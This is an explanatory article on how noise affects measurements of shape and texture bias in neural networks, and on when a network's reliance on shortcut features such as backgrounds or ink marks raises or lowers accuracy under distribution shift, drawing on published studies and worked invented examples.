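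Attenuation also affects Jordan's comparison of the ImageNet test sets. Accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were correlated (R² = 0.14), perhaps because both contain many sketch-like images. For every other pair, R² was below 0.01. However, the reliability of ordinary ImageNet accuracy was only 0.083, so noise could hide a modest relation between it and accuracy on sketches. An observed R² of 0.01 would correspond to a true R² of at least 0.01/0.083 = 0.12.

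Reversing the formula, by dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, can give impossible values when the reliabilities are poorly estimated. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how difficult training images were, separately for each of 100 classes, and corrected the results for noise between seeds. Some estimated reliabilities were near zero or negative, and the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value for 70 of the classes, with the largest about 24,000. Li and Ni recommend making the correction only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals as the reliabilities.

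The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. In the same study, errors in two scores from the same training run had a correlation of 0.28, which can make the relation between the scores look stronger than it is. Accuracy and bias tests use different images, so their sampling errors should be largely unrelated. However, the scores could still share errors if both come from a single late checkpoint that is unusual for its run.

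### Were the bias differences of 2017 real?

Ritter and colleagues described the variation in shape bias among their 15 networks as large, but they did not check how much of it was noise. Their published means allow a rough check. If the networks had no real differences, and each answered every triple by an independent coin flip that came up "shape" at the average rate p, the standard deviation of their scores over N triples would be √[p(1 − p)/N]. The paper does not include the coin-flip column below, which is calculated from its published means.

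| Triples | Stage of training | Mean shape bias | SD from coin flips | Observed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 laboratory | start | 0.448 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| 50 laboratory | end | 0.628 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 30 real-object | start | 0.593 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 30 real-object | end | 0.958 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

At the end of training, the networks' scores varied less on the laboratory triples than coin flips would, and about as much on the real-object triples. A standard deviation from 15 networks is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the one on the laboratory triples runs from about 0.036 to 0.077. The published standard deviations therefore don't show whether the seeds produced real differences in shape bias.

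Accuracy also varies less than bias between runs partly because it is measured on more examples. Jordan's ResNet-18 networks had nearly equal scores on ImageNet because the test set has 50,000 images. On a random 50 of those images, noise alone would give the same networks' accuracies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The bias scores, measured on 50 triples, had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which is not much larger.

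Small tests also make the scores of current language models noisy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the seed used to generate answers. Scores on the two smallest benchmarks, with 30 and 40 questions, were especially unstable, and the reported standard deviations between seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points. On benchmarks that small, one more correct answer raises the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least 10 evaluations. For the triple test, using more triples would help, but repeating the evaluation would not, because a trained image classifier gives the same answer to the same triple every time.

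### Why the coin-flip figure can be wrong

The coin-flip calculation assumes that every triple is equally likely to produce a shape answer. In practice, some triples probably get the same answer from almost every network, either because the shape match is nearly perfect or because the colours are so striking. Such triples add nothing to the differences between networks. If the triples' individual shape rates have variance V, independent answers give a score variance of

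[p(1 − p) − V] / N

so unequal items always lower the figure. The usual error bar for accuracy was too large for the same reason.

The effect could be big enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose every network matches the same 23 of the 50 laboratory triples by shape and the same 10 by colour, and the other 17 are fair coin flips. The mean is still (23 + 8.5)/50 = 0.63, as observed, but the standard deviation from noise falls to √(17 × 0.25)/50 = 0.041. The observed standard deviation of 0.049 would then exceed the noise, and the reliability of the bias score would be about 0.3.

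In this invented case, if the Inception networks' accuracies were as reliable as those of Jordan's ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, even a perfect relation between accuracy and bias would give an expected correlation of only √(0.083 × 0.3) ≈ 0.16. The observed correlation of 0.15 would then fit a perfect relation about as well as a weak one, and no relation at all would also remain plausible.

Related items can have the opposite effect. The 50 laboratory triples are 10 groups of objects on five backgrounds, and a network that matches one group by colour on a white background may also do so on the other four. If answers within a group have correlation c, the coin-flip variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4c. With c = 0.25, the standard deviation rises from 0.068 to 0.097. With c = 1, the test effectively has 10 items and the standard deviation is 0.153. Whether this extra variance counts as noise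 depends on the claim. A network that always matches funnels by colour does differ from one that doesn't, but this difference is weak evidence of how either would treat other objects.

The standard cue-conflict test has both problems. Kim and colleagues point out that its 1,280 images combine only 160 shape sources with 48 texture sources, and that it uses some sources more often than others. The items are also unequal, since some shapes, such as a keyboard under the texture of an elephant, are unrecognisable. Suppose a network names one of the two cues on 60% of the images and has a shape bias of 0.2. If its answers were independent, the standard deviation of the shape bias would be 1.4 points. If images with the same texture source always got the same kind of answer, it could be nearly 6 points. Dividing by the square root of 1,280, or of the number of counted answers, may therefore make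 the error bar too small.

### What item-level data would settle

The overall scores don't show how unequal or how closely related the triples were. Researchers would need each network's answer to each triple. They could then use Jordan's estimator to find the variance in true bias, counting shape choices instead of errors, because the estimator's proof doesn't depend on which kind of response is counted. For the laboratory set, they would have to treat each group of objects as one item and average its score over the five backgrounds. The comparison would then be the right one, although the estimate would still be imprecise with only ten groups and 15 networks.

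A simpler check, similar to Jordan's split-half test, would be to correlate the 15 networks' scores on the laboratory triples with their scores on the real-object triples. If some seeds produce a generally stronger preference for shape, the networks trained from them should tend to score higher on both sets. Ritter and colleagues measured both scores but did not report the correlation. The bias that Matching Networks inherited from the Inception networks cannot substitute for this comparison, because both kinds of network were evaluated with the same test.

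In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of game-playing agent from 30 seeds each, tested them on 64 maps and repeated every evaluation three times. Item-level records made it possible to separate real differences between seeds from differences between maps, from the tendency of particular seeds to do well on particular maps, and from randomness in the evaluation. About 10 pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task needed about 100, because evaluation noise made up 76% of that verdict's variance.

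The triple test also records only which candidate is closer to the probe, not how much closer. A network that places the shape match slightly closer gets the same score as one that places it much closer, even though a tiny change in the first network's activations can reverse its answer. Researchers could instead record the difference between the two distances for each triple, scaled so that networks with larger activations don't count for more. This might rank networks more reliably with the same images, although nobody has tested it on the 2017 networks.

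## When does accuracy depend on which feature a network uses?

Feature bias affects accuracy only on test items where the features point to different answers. If such items are rare, or if each feature is right on about half of them, networks with very different biases can have nearly the same true accuracy. Otherwise, accuracy rises as a network relies more on the feature that is right more often on those items. The same bias can therefore raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another.

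### A model with two cues

The following model is a deliberate simplification and does not come from a published study. Consider a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or harmless. Cue A is the presence of a surgeon's ink marks, and cue B is the appearance of the lesion itself. Four quantities describe the classifier and its test:

- q is the share of test items on which the cues disagree.
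- b is the probability that the network follows cue A on one of those items, so it measures feature bias towards A.
- p is the share of those items on which A is right. B is right on the rest, because with two classes one of the cues must be.
- c is the network's accuracy on all other items, where the cues agree.

When the cues disagree, the network is right if it follows A and A is right, or if it follows B and B is right. This gives

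accuracy = (1 − q)c + q[bp + (1 − b)(1 − p)]

and collecting the terms in b gives

accuracy = (1 − q)c + q(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)b

A graph of accuracy against b is therefore a straight line with slope q(2p − 1). The table gives three points on each of four such lines, with c fixed at 95%.

| Cues disagree on | A is right on | Accuracy at b = 0 | at b = 0.5 | at b = 1 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
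| 0% of items | – | 95% | 95% | 95% | flat |
| 20% of items | 50% of these | 86% | 86% | 86% | flat |
| 20% of items | 80% of these | 80% | 86% | 92% | rising |
| 20% of items | 20% of these | 92% | 86% | 80% | falling |

Whether following A raises or lowers accuracy depends on p, not on how well A predicts the label overall. Suppose the ink marks (A) and the lesion's appearance agree and are right on 95% of lesions, and disagree on the other 5%, where the ink marks are right one fifth of the time. The ink marks are then right on 96% of all lesions and the appearance on 99%, so a network loses accuracy by following the ink marks instead of the appearance.

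### A small gain on one test and a large loss on another

Suppose the marks and the appearance disagree on 2% of lesions at the clinic that supplied the training data, and the marks are right on 65% of these. The slope of accuracy against b is then 0.02 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = 0.006. If b has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, about the same as that of the shape-bias scores of the 15 Inception networks on the laboratory triples, then accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.006 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points.

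At a second clinic, surgeons draw marks at random and the appearance of a lesion always gives the right answer. The marks now disagree with the appearance on half the lesions and are wrong every time they do, so q = 0.5, p = 0 and the slope is −0.5. The same differences in bias now make accuracy vary by 2.5 points, in the opposite direction. Two invented networks, E and F, show the effect when c is 95%:

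| | Network E (b = 0.60) | Network F (b = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the first clinic | 94.16% | 94.22% |
| Accuracy at the second clinic | 67.5% | 62.5% |

An engineer with a large enough test set from the first clinic would choose network F, even though it is 5 points less accurate at the second. On 10,000 photographs from the first clinic, F's advantage is only six correct answers, which measurement noise would easily hide. The marks carry no information at the second clinic, so relying on them lowers accuracy there even though they are not misleading on average.

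### Two assumptions that can fail

The model assumes that c does not vary with b. Because the cues agree on most items, even a slight change in c with b can outweigh the effect of bias. Network F would lose its lead at the first clinic if it were 0.07 points less accurate than network E on the lesions where the cues agree.

The model also assumes that a network's choice of cue is independent of which cue is right. With p = 0.65, a network that follows the marks on a random 65% of the conflict items gets 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of them right. A network that follows the marks on exactly those items where they are right gets every conflict item right. Both networks have b = 0.65, so a conflict test that measures only b can't distinguish them.

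With more than two classes, a network's answer can match neither cue, as often happens in the cue-conflict test, and both cues can be wrong.

### Forced and optional shortcuts

At the first clinic, the ink marks are a forced shortcut, meaning that the most accurate predictor has to use them. D'Amour and colleagues call the resulting failure structural. If the marks and the appearance always agreed in the training data, the marks would be an optional shortcut and the recipe would be underspecified. The small network that learned the location of stars and moons instead of their shape used an optional shortcut, because location and shape always agreed in its training pictures.

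D'Amour and colleagues link optional shortcuts to a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for data in which some combinations of conditions never occur. If no training photograph shows a star where the moons usually are, the photographs contain no evidence about which feature to follow in that case. They argue that in many perception tasks the relevant features alone can identify the label with high certainty, so a good predictor doesn't need the shortcut. Training a network to ignore an optional shortcut need not reduce its accuracy, but removing a forced one must lower the best possible accuracy.

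The distinction is partly a matter of degree. At the first clinic, a network that always followed the marks would be only 0.6 points more accurate than one that never did. Reaching the highest accuracy requires the shortcut in principle, but the gain is small enough that trained networks could still differ in how much they use it.

A network may also use a shortcut that lowers its accuracy. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks so easy that the classifiers should not have needed a shortcut. The classifiers still used one because of how it skewed the training data. A network's use of a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that it needed the shortcut to be accurate.

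*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* contains a recent example of a forced shortcut, although the task is to predict a number instead of a class. The model predicts how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values without changing their order does not affect which one wins, but it does change many of the model's input features.

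A model using all the features had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect prediction) on the original problems but 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both. The features that stretching can change thus raised R² by 0.40 on the original problems and lowered it by 0.22 on the stretched ones. Computing the features from ranks gave an R² of 0.66 on both kinds of problem, but this method came last when the researchers compared methods by ordinary test scores.

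### Why accuracies usually rise together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher accuracy on data from the training distribution usually also had higher accuracy on shifted data, whereas the two-clinic example suggests that the opposite might often happen. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and tested each on both kinds of data. When they plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%, the points usually fell close to a rising straight line.

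| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | new camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
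| Wildlife photographs | new camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved CIFAR-10 models along the same line relating accuracy on the original test data to accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues concluded that, for shifts where this pattern holds, improving accuracy on the original data reliably improves accuracy on the shifted data, though they left open whether this is the best way to improve it.

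These results are compatible with a trade-off between similar networks. Suppose that networks differ in c, their general skill, as well as in b, and that the two are unrelated. If q′ and p′ describe the shifted test, the covariance of the two accuracies is

(1 − q)(1 − q′) × variance of c + q(2p − 1) × q′(2p′ − 1) × variance of b

The skill term is always positive, but the bias term is negative when the shift makes a useful cue harmful. For the two clinics, the sum is 0.49 × variance of c − 0.003 × variance of b. If b has a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation between the clinics is negative only when the standard deviation of c is below about 0.4 points. c may vary that little among networks that differ only in their seeds, but it varies more in a collection that includes nearest-neighbour classifiers.

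If c had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation would be 0.89 (an R² of only 0.80), even though bias would change accuracy at the second clinic by 2.5 points. An R² above 0.99 suggests that differences in bias had little effect on accuracy in the shifted tests that Miller and colleagues used, either because the networks had similar biases or because the shifts did not make the cues misleading. They did not measure feature bias, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

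The satellite images support the second explanation. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for shortcuts, points out that the shifted satellite test uses images from later years and does not reverse the links between region and label in the training data. Good performance on this test is therefore weak evidence that networks can classify accurately without using those links.

Miller and colleagues also offer a theory for the straight lines. They consider two classes whose items form two round clouds in a space of d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance of each cloud's centre from the origin by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, then displaces the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in a high-dimensional space,

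probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(accuracy)

The probit function converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy has a shifted probit of 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.15, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87.5%. A classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5%, so the order of the classifiers does not change.

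The random direction hardly matters because, in many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the direction any given classifier uses. The proof requires the shift to be independent of the trained classifier. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the relation can fail if someone chooses the shift after seeing which features the classifiers rely on. A change of clinic that makes ink marks useless is closer to that case than to a random shift.

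They also found exceptions in their own experiments. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, but R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. The largest exception was Camelyon17, where networks look for breast cancer in tissue images and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on unshifted images had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted test. This spread remained after averaging ten runs of each model, so it did not come only from differences between random seeds. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it.

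### Inverse relations in real data

Camelyon17 also provides some of the best evidence of a trade-off. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with 10 networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from 10 seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.

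For most of the ten original networks, the retrained versions with higher accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. This pattern came mostly from how long the networks were retrained, and the retraining seed made little difference. The pattern is therefore evidence about checkpoints more than about finished networks from different seeds. The differences in accuracy were small, and some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots.

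To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 versions of the last layer in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the versions in each group to rely on different features. The inverse relation was much clearer among these models. In several plots, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the old hospitals and then fell, so the best model for the new hospital was not the most accurate one for the old hospitals. The penalty produces models that ordinary training might rarely find, so the experiment shows which trade-offs are possible but not how common they are.

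The researchers then tested five other datasets without the penalty, using standard training methods and ten seeds for each.

| Dataset and task | Relation between accuracy and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land birds or water birds | clear trade-off |
| Research abstracts: subject category | clear trade-off |
| Online comments: toxic or not | trade-off when training the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
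| Yearbook portraits: male or female | mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| Hospital records: readmission | mostly positive |

Waterbirds comes closest to the two-cue model. Its images show birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the usual pairing of bird and background in the training images is reversed in the test images. Relying on the background therefore raises a network's accuracy in training and lowers it in the test. The abstracts, portraits and hospital records test a change over time that nobody designed to defeat a particular feature.

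Teney and colleagues call the cause misspecification, because the training objective rewards something other than what the user wants. They prove it can occur even in linear regression. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the quantity to predict is y = x + e, where x is a reliable feature and e is noise with variance 1. A second feature is s = y + n, where n is separate noise, also with variance 1 in the training data.

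Predicting y from x alone gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both features, 0.5x + 0.5s, halves the error to 0.5. If the variance of n rises to 9 under shifted conditions, the error of the combined prediction, y − 0.5x − 0.5s = 0.5e − 0.5n, has a mean square of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. This is two and a half times the error from using x alone. More training data would not help, because 0.5x + 0.5s is already the best predictor for the distribution the data comes from.

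### How selecting models hides a trade-off

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations in real data because the usual ways of choosing models remove the evidence. Six invented results for two pretrained networks, retrained for different lengths of time, illustrate the problem.

| Epochs of retraining | Network G: accuracy | Network G: shifted accuracy | Network H: accuracy | Network H: shifted accuracy |
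|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 80% | 93.0% | 70% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 78% | 93.2% | 68% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 76% | 93.4% | 66% |

Each network loses four points of shifted accuracy as its accuracy rises by 0.4 points. A researcher who trains every model for 10 epochs sees only the bottom row, where two models have the same accuracy but different shifted accuracies, which looks like underspecification with no trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced this effect with their Camelyon17 models by plotting only those retrained for 10 epochs, with all ten pretraining seeds together. The points formed a vertical line, as they had in an earlier large study that reported no trade-off.

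Selecting the most accurate models has a similar effect. *Spawrious* reported no correlation between accuracy and shifted accuracy, but its methods had all been tuned for accuracy and reached 98% to 99%. Teney and colleagues accept that the statement is correct but object that the experiment could not have found a correlation. The same criticism applies to comparisons between seeds, because finished runs of one recipe usually differ very little in accuracy. A flat or vertical pattern among them does not rule out a trade-off across a wider range of models.

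A straight line may also summarize the relation poorly. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared models' accuracy across subpopulations and found that the plotted points formed a moon shape when the data contained a spurious correlation. Teney and colleagues describe the pattern as a negative relation among some models and a positive one among others, with a transition between them. A linear correlation coefficient can miss this pattern.

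The moon shape also undermines a method for predicting shifted accuracy without labels. The method measures agreement, the share of items on which two networks give the same answer, and relies on agreement and accuracy following the same line. With a spurious correlation, agreement was higher than accuracy would suggest, possibly because networks that share a shortcut make the same mistakes.

The choice of shifted test can also change the sign of a relation. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published scores on several tests of how well training methods prevent reliance on shortcuts. Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, another image benchmark. Scores on both varied by about 6 points between methods, so the disagreement was not due to one test having become too easy. In the two-cue model, this can happen whenever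 two tests have different values of p, since a cue that misleads on one may help on the other.

### Label noise can reverse the relation

Errors in the training labels can turn a shortcut that accuracy penalises into one that it rewards. Suppose that the recorded labels in a version of Colored-MNIST are wrong for a share η of the digits. A network that reads every digit perfectly then matches the recorded label on a share 1 − η. Let colour match the recorded label on a share s, independently of the errors. The share of items on which only colour is right is ηs, and the share on which only the digit is right is (1 − η)(1 − s). In the two-cue model, these shares are qp and q(1 − p), so the slope is

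ηs − (1 − η)(1 − s) = s + η − 1

If colour matches 90% of recorded labels, the slope of accuracy against colour bias is −0.10 when all the labels are correct and +0.15 when a quarter of them are wrong. The slope becomes positive once the share of wrong labels exceeds 10%, which is the share that colour doesn't match. On a test with correct labels where colour matches only 10% of them, the slope is −0.90, so a network that follows colour does badly.

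Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found such a reversal on Colored-MNIST. They trained small networks of different widths until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on shifted data with clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise in training, networks that were more accurate on unshifted data were also more accurate on the shifted data. With more noise, the correlation became negative.

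The researchers repeated the experiment on satellite images with about 400 larger networks, using five architectures and a range of widths, learning rates and weight decays (weight decay limits the size of the weights). The networks had to classify what each image showed into one of five classes. In the training data, 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of class and world region. The researchers added label noise at a rate of 0.5 and tested the networks on the original shifted test set of later images.

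| Training condition | Relation between accuracy and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Region shortcut, clean labels, all fitted | positive |
| Region shortcut, noisy labels, all fitted | negative |
| Region shortcut, noisy labels, not all fitted | positive but weaker |
| No region shortcut, noisy labels | almost zero |

In this experiment, neither the shortcut nor the noise alone produced a negative correlation. The networks also had to memorise the wrong labels. The two-cue formula has no term for memorisation, so it does not explain this. The relation in the third row may be positive because the group includes narrower networks and runs stopped early, which may differ more in general skill. Sanyal and colleagues give another explanation. The relevant features can't account for a wrong label, so a network that fits one must use irrelevant details of the image. Small weights on many such details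 do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can push them all in the same direction.

Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 200 irrelevant features. If a shift lowers each feature by 0.25, the classifier's score falls by 200 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. It now misclassifies every item that it had classified correctly with a score between 0 and 1. A larger training set with the same rate of label errors contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one relevant and 299 irrelevant features, more data raised accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data when 20% of the labels were wrong, and raised both when the labels were clean.

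These simulations are close to a worst case, because Sanyal and colleagues set the direction of the shift from the trained classifier's own weights. When they turned the shift away from that direction, the negative relation weakened and eventually became positive. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' theory that a shift must be independent of the classifier to produce a positive linear relation. The satellite experiment is stronger evidence that the reversal can happen without a shift based on the classifier's weights, although its noise rate is far higher than a careful engineer would accept.

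### The trade-off in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures and are not trained for one fixed list of classes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models also depend on misleading features. In one of their examples, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

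To build the test, the researchers collected 11,225 wrong answers that GPT-4o had given on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading feature seemed to have caused, which left 194. For each, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where removing the feature raised the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

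All 15 models in the study did worse than random guessing on the 124 original pictures. The best scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing, while scores on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks ranged from 64% to 85%. The scores on the pictures are low partly because GPT-4o had got every one of them wrong, and other models may make similar mistakes.

The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, on some of the cases and tested them on misleading features that were not in the fine-tuning data.

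| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: misleading pictures | Qwen: ordinary questions | Llama: misleading pictures | Llama: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original misleading pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

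Fine-tuning on generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's score on misleading pictures but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues also varied the proportion of misleading pictures in the fine-tuning data, and found that a higher proportion raised the score on misleading pictures and lowered the score on ordinary questions. They suggest that the models may depend on shortcuts to perform as well as they do on ordinary questions.

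The size of the loss makes this explanation doubtful. Misleading pictures correspond to q = 1 and p = 0 in the two-cue model, so Qwen's gain of 43.2 points implies that b fell by about 0.43. For that change to lower accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points, q(2p − 1) would have to be 14/43.2 = 0.32. The shortcut would then have to give the right answer, and the rest of the picture a wrong one, on at least 32% of ordinary questions. The calculation is rough, because the questions have more than two possible answers and the misleading pictures may be harder in other ways. It still suggests that fine-tuning also damaged the model's general skill, contrary to the assumption that c stays fixed. Fine-tuning on ten generated pictures per case may have taught the models to avoid the obvious answer even when it was right. Fine-tuning on the generated pictures without the misleading feature would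 help to test this.

Other results also suggest that at least part of these models' reliance on misleading features is optional. Fine-tuning Qwen on the original misleading pictures raised its score on new ones by about 10 points with no loss on ordinary questions, although Llama lost 7 points. The gain is uncertain because each test set contained only about 25 original pictures. Yang and colleagues also prompted the models to describe any misleading features before answering. This raised GPT-4o's score on misleading pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only 2 points. Llama gained 14.5 points on misleading pictures with almost no loss on ordinary questions, and Qwen improved on both.

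## What decides which feature a run comes to rely on?

The training recipe mostly decides which feature a run comes to rely on. When two features predict the training labels equally well, networks trained from different seeds usually rely on the same one, which tends to be the one that is easier to extract from the input. Changing the recipe can change which feature they use, as augmentation does when it weakens a network's preference for texture. The seed matters more when training can end in several distinct kinds of solution, which happens with some fine-tuned language models.

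### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). To vary the two separately, they made a synthetic two-class dataset in which every item has a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. Each value is centred on +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. When a value's μ is 1.28, its sign matches the class 90% of the time, so the feature's predictivity is 0.9.

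The network does not receive these values directly. Its input is

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without adding any information about the label. In natural images, a background that fills most of the picture may have the same advantage over a small object in the foreground.

Shortcut bias is again a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the optimal classifier. To measure reliance, the researchers recorded decisions at 900 evenly spaced pairs of values. If a_s is the share of decisions that match the sign of the shortcut and a_c the share that match the sign of the core feature, their measure amounts to

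reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the core feature 0.9, and their correlation within each class is 0.6, as in some of the experiments. We can calculate that the optimal classifier matches the core feature at 92% of the points and the shortcut at 58%, which gives a reliance of −0.67. A linear classifier that matches each feature at 75% of the points has a reliance of 0 and therefore a shortcut bias of 0.67. Its accuracy would be 90.0%, compared with 90.7% for the optimal classifier. The difference is only seven items in a validation set of 1,000, so the bias would be hard to detect from accuracy. A classifier that used the shortcut alone would score 85%, which would be easier to notice.

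When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. They could even prefer the less predictive feature if its advantage in availability was large enough. This shortcut bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed relatively little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, was enough to produce it.

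Hermann and colleagues explain this contrast with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a weight update on one input changes the network's output on another. In their analysis, a linear network is no more sensitive to an available feature than to a less available one, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and μ. A ReLU network would therefore be more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 (μ = 1.04) than to a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28) once the shortcut was about 1.24 times as available.

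The proof assumes an extremely wide two-layer network, little variation within each class and a simplified formula for the ReLU kernel. It shows the direction of the bias but does not reliably indicate its size, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative.

Experiments with images support the idea that availability matters. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. The networks relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped networks classify birds on misleading backgrounds.

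### Which of several perfect cues wins?

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter test, in which every cue predicts the class perfectly. The training images were simple drawings whose colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so all the images of one class might be small red triangles. The researchers then showed the networks new combinations, such as a small blue triangle, to find out which cue each network had learned.

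A simple feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all relied on colour more than on any other cue, and this held across 10 random initialisations. The feedforward network and the transformer used colour almost exclusively. Each network could have fit the training labels perfectly using any one of the four cues, so accuracy on images of the same kind could not have shown which one it used.

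To find out why networks came to rely on colour, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how much of parameter space, the set of all possible weight settings, leads to each solution. They trained a ResNet to use a chosen cue, shifted its weights in a random direction, then retrained it and checked whether it still used that cue. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that started from the other solutions switched to colour more often as the shifts grew.

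The researchers also measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn it with under 1% training error.

| Cue | Preference in the ResNet | Rank by size of region | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

They argue that simple functions occupy far more of parameter space than complex ones, so training is more likely to find them. The table mostly fits this explanation, although scale and shape swap positions in the third column. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a cue, so the complexity estimate is specific to ResNets.

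The researchers found a curved path between the colour and orientation solutions along which the loss on the training distribution stayed near zero. The networks switched from relying on orientation to relying on colour close to the orientation end, and relied mainly on colour along the rest of the path. Neither loss nor accuracy would have shown where the switch happened.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found an even more extreme preference for simple features. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. In one of their datasets, a single cut along one feature separated the two classes, while along each of the other 49 features the classes alternated in five bands. Any one feature was enough to predict the class perfectly.

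The trained networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling the values of all 49 complex features left the networks' ranking of the examples unchanged, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. When each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, four standard architectures also used only the digit, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

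Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the data has a simple feature, a three-band feature and many random inputs. It also assumes that the initial weights are small, the output weights are fixed, and the training set is at least as large as a multiple of the square of the number of inputs. Under these conditions, with high probability, the weights on the simple feature grow far larger than those on the three-band feature.

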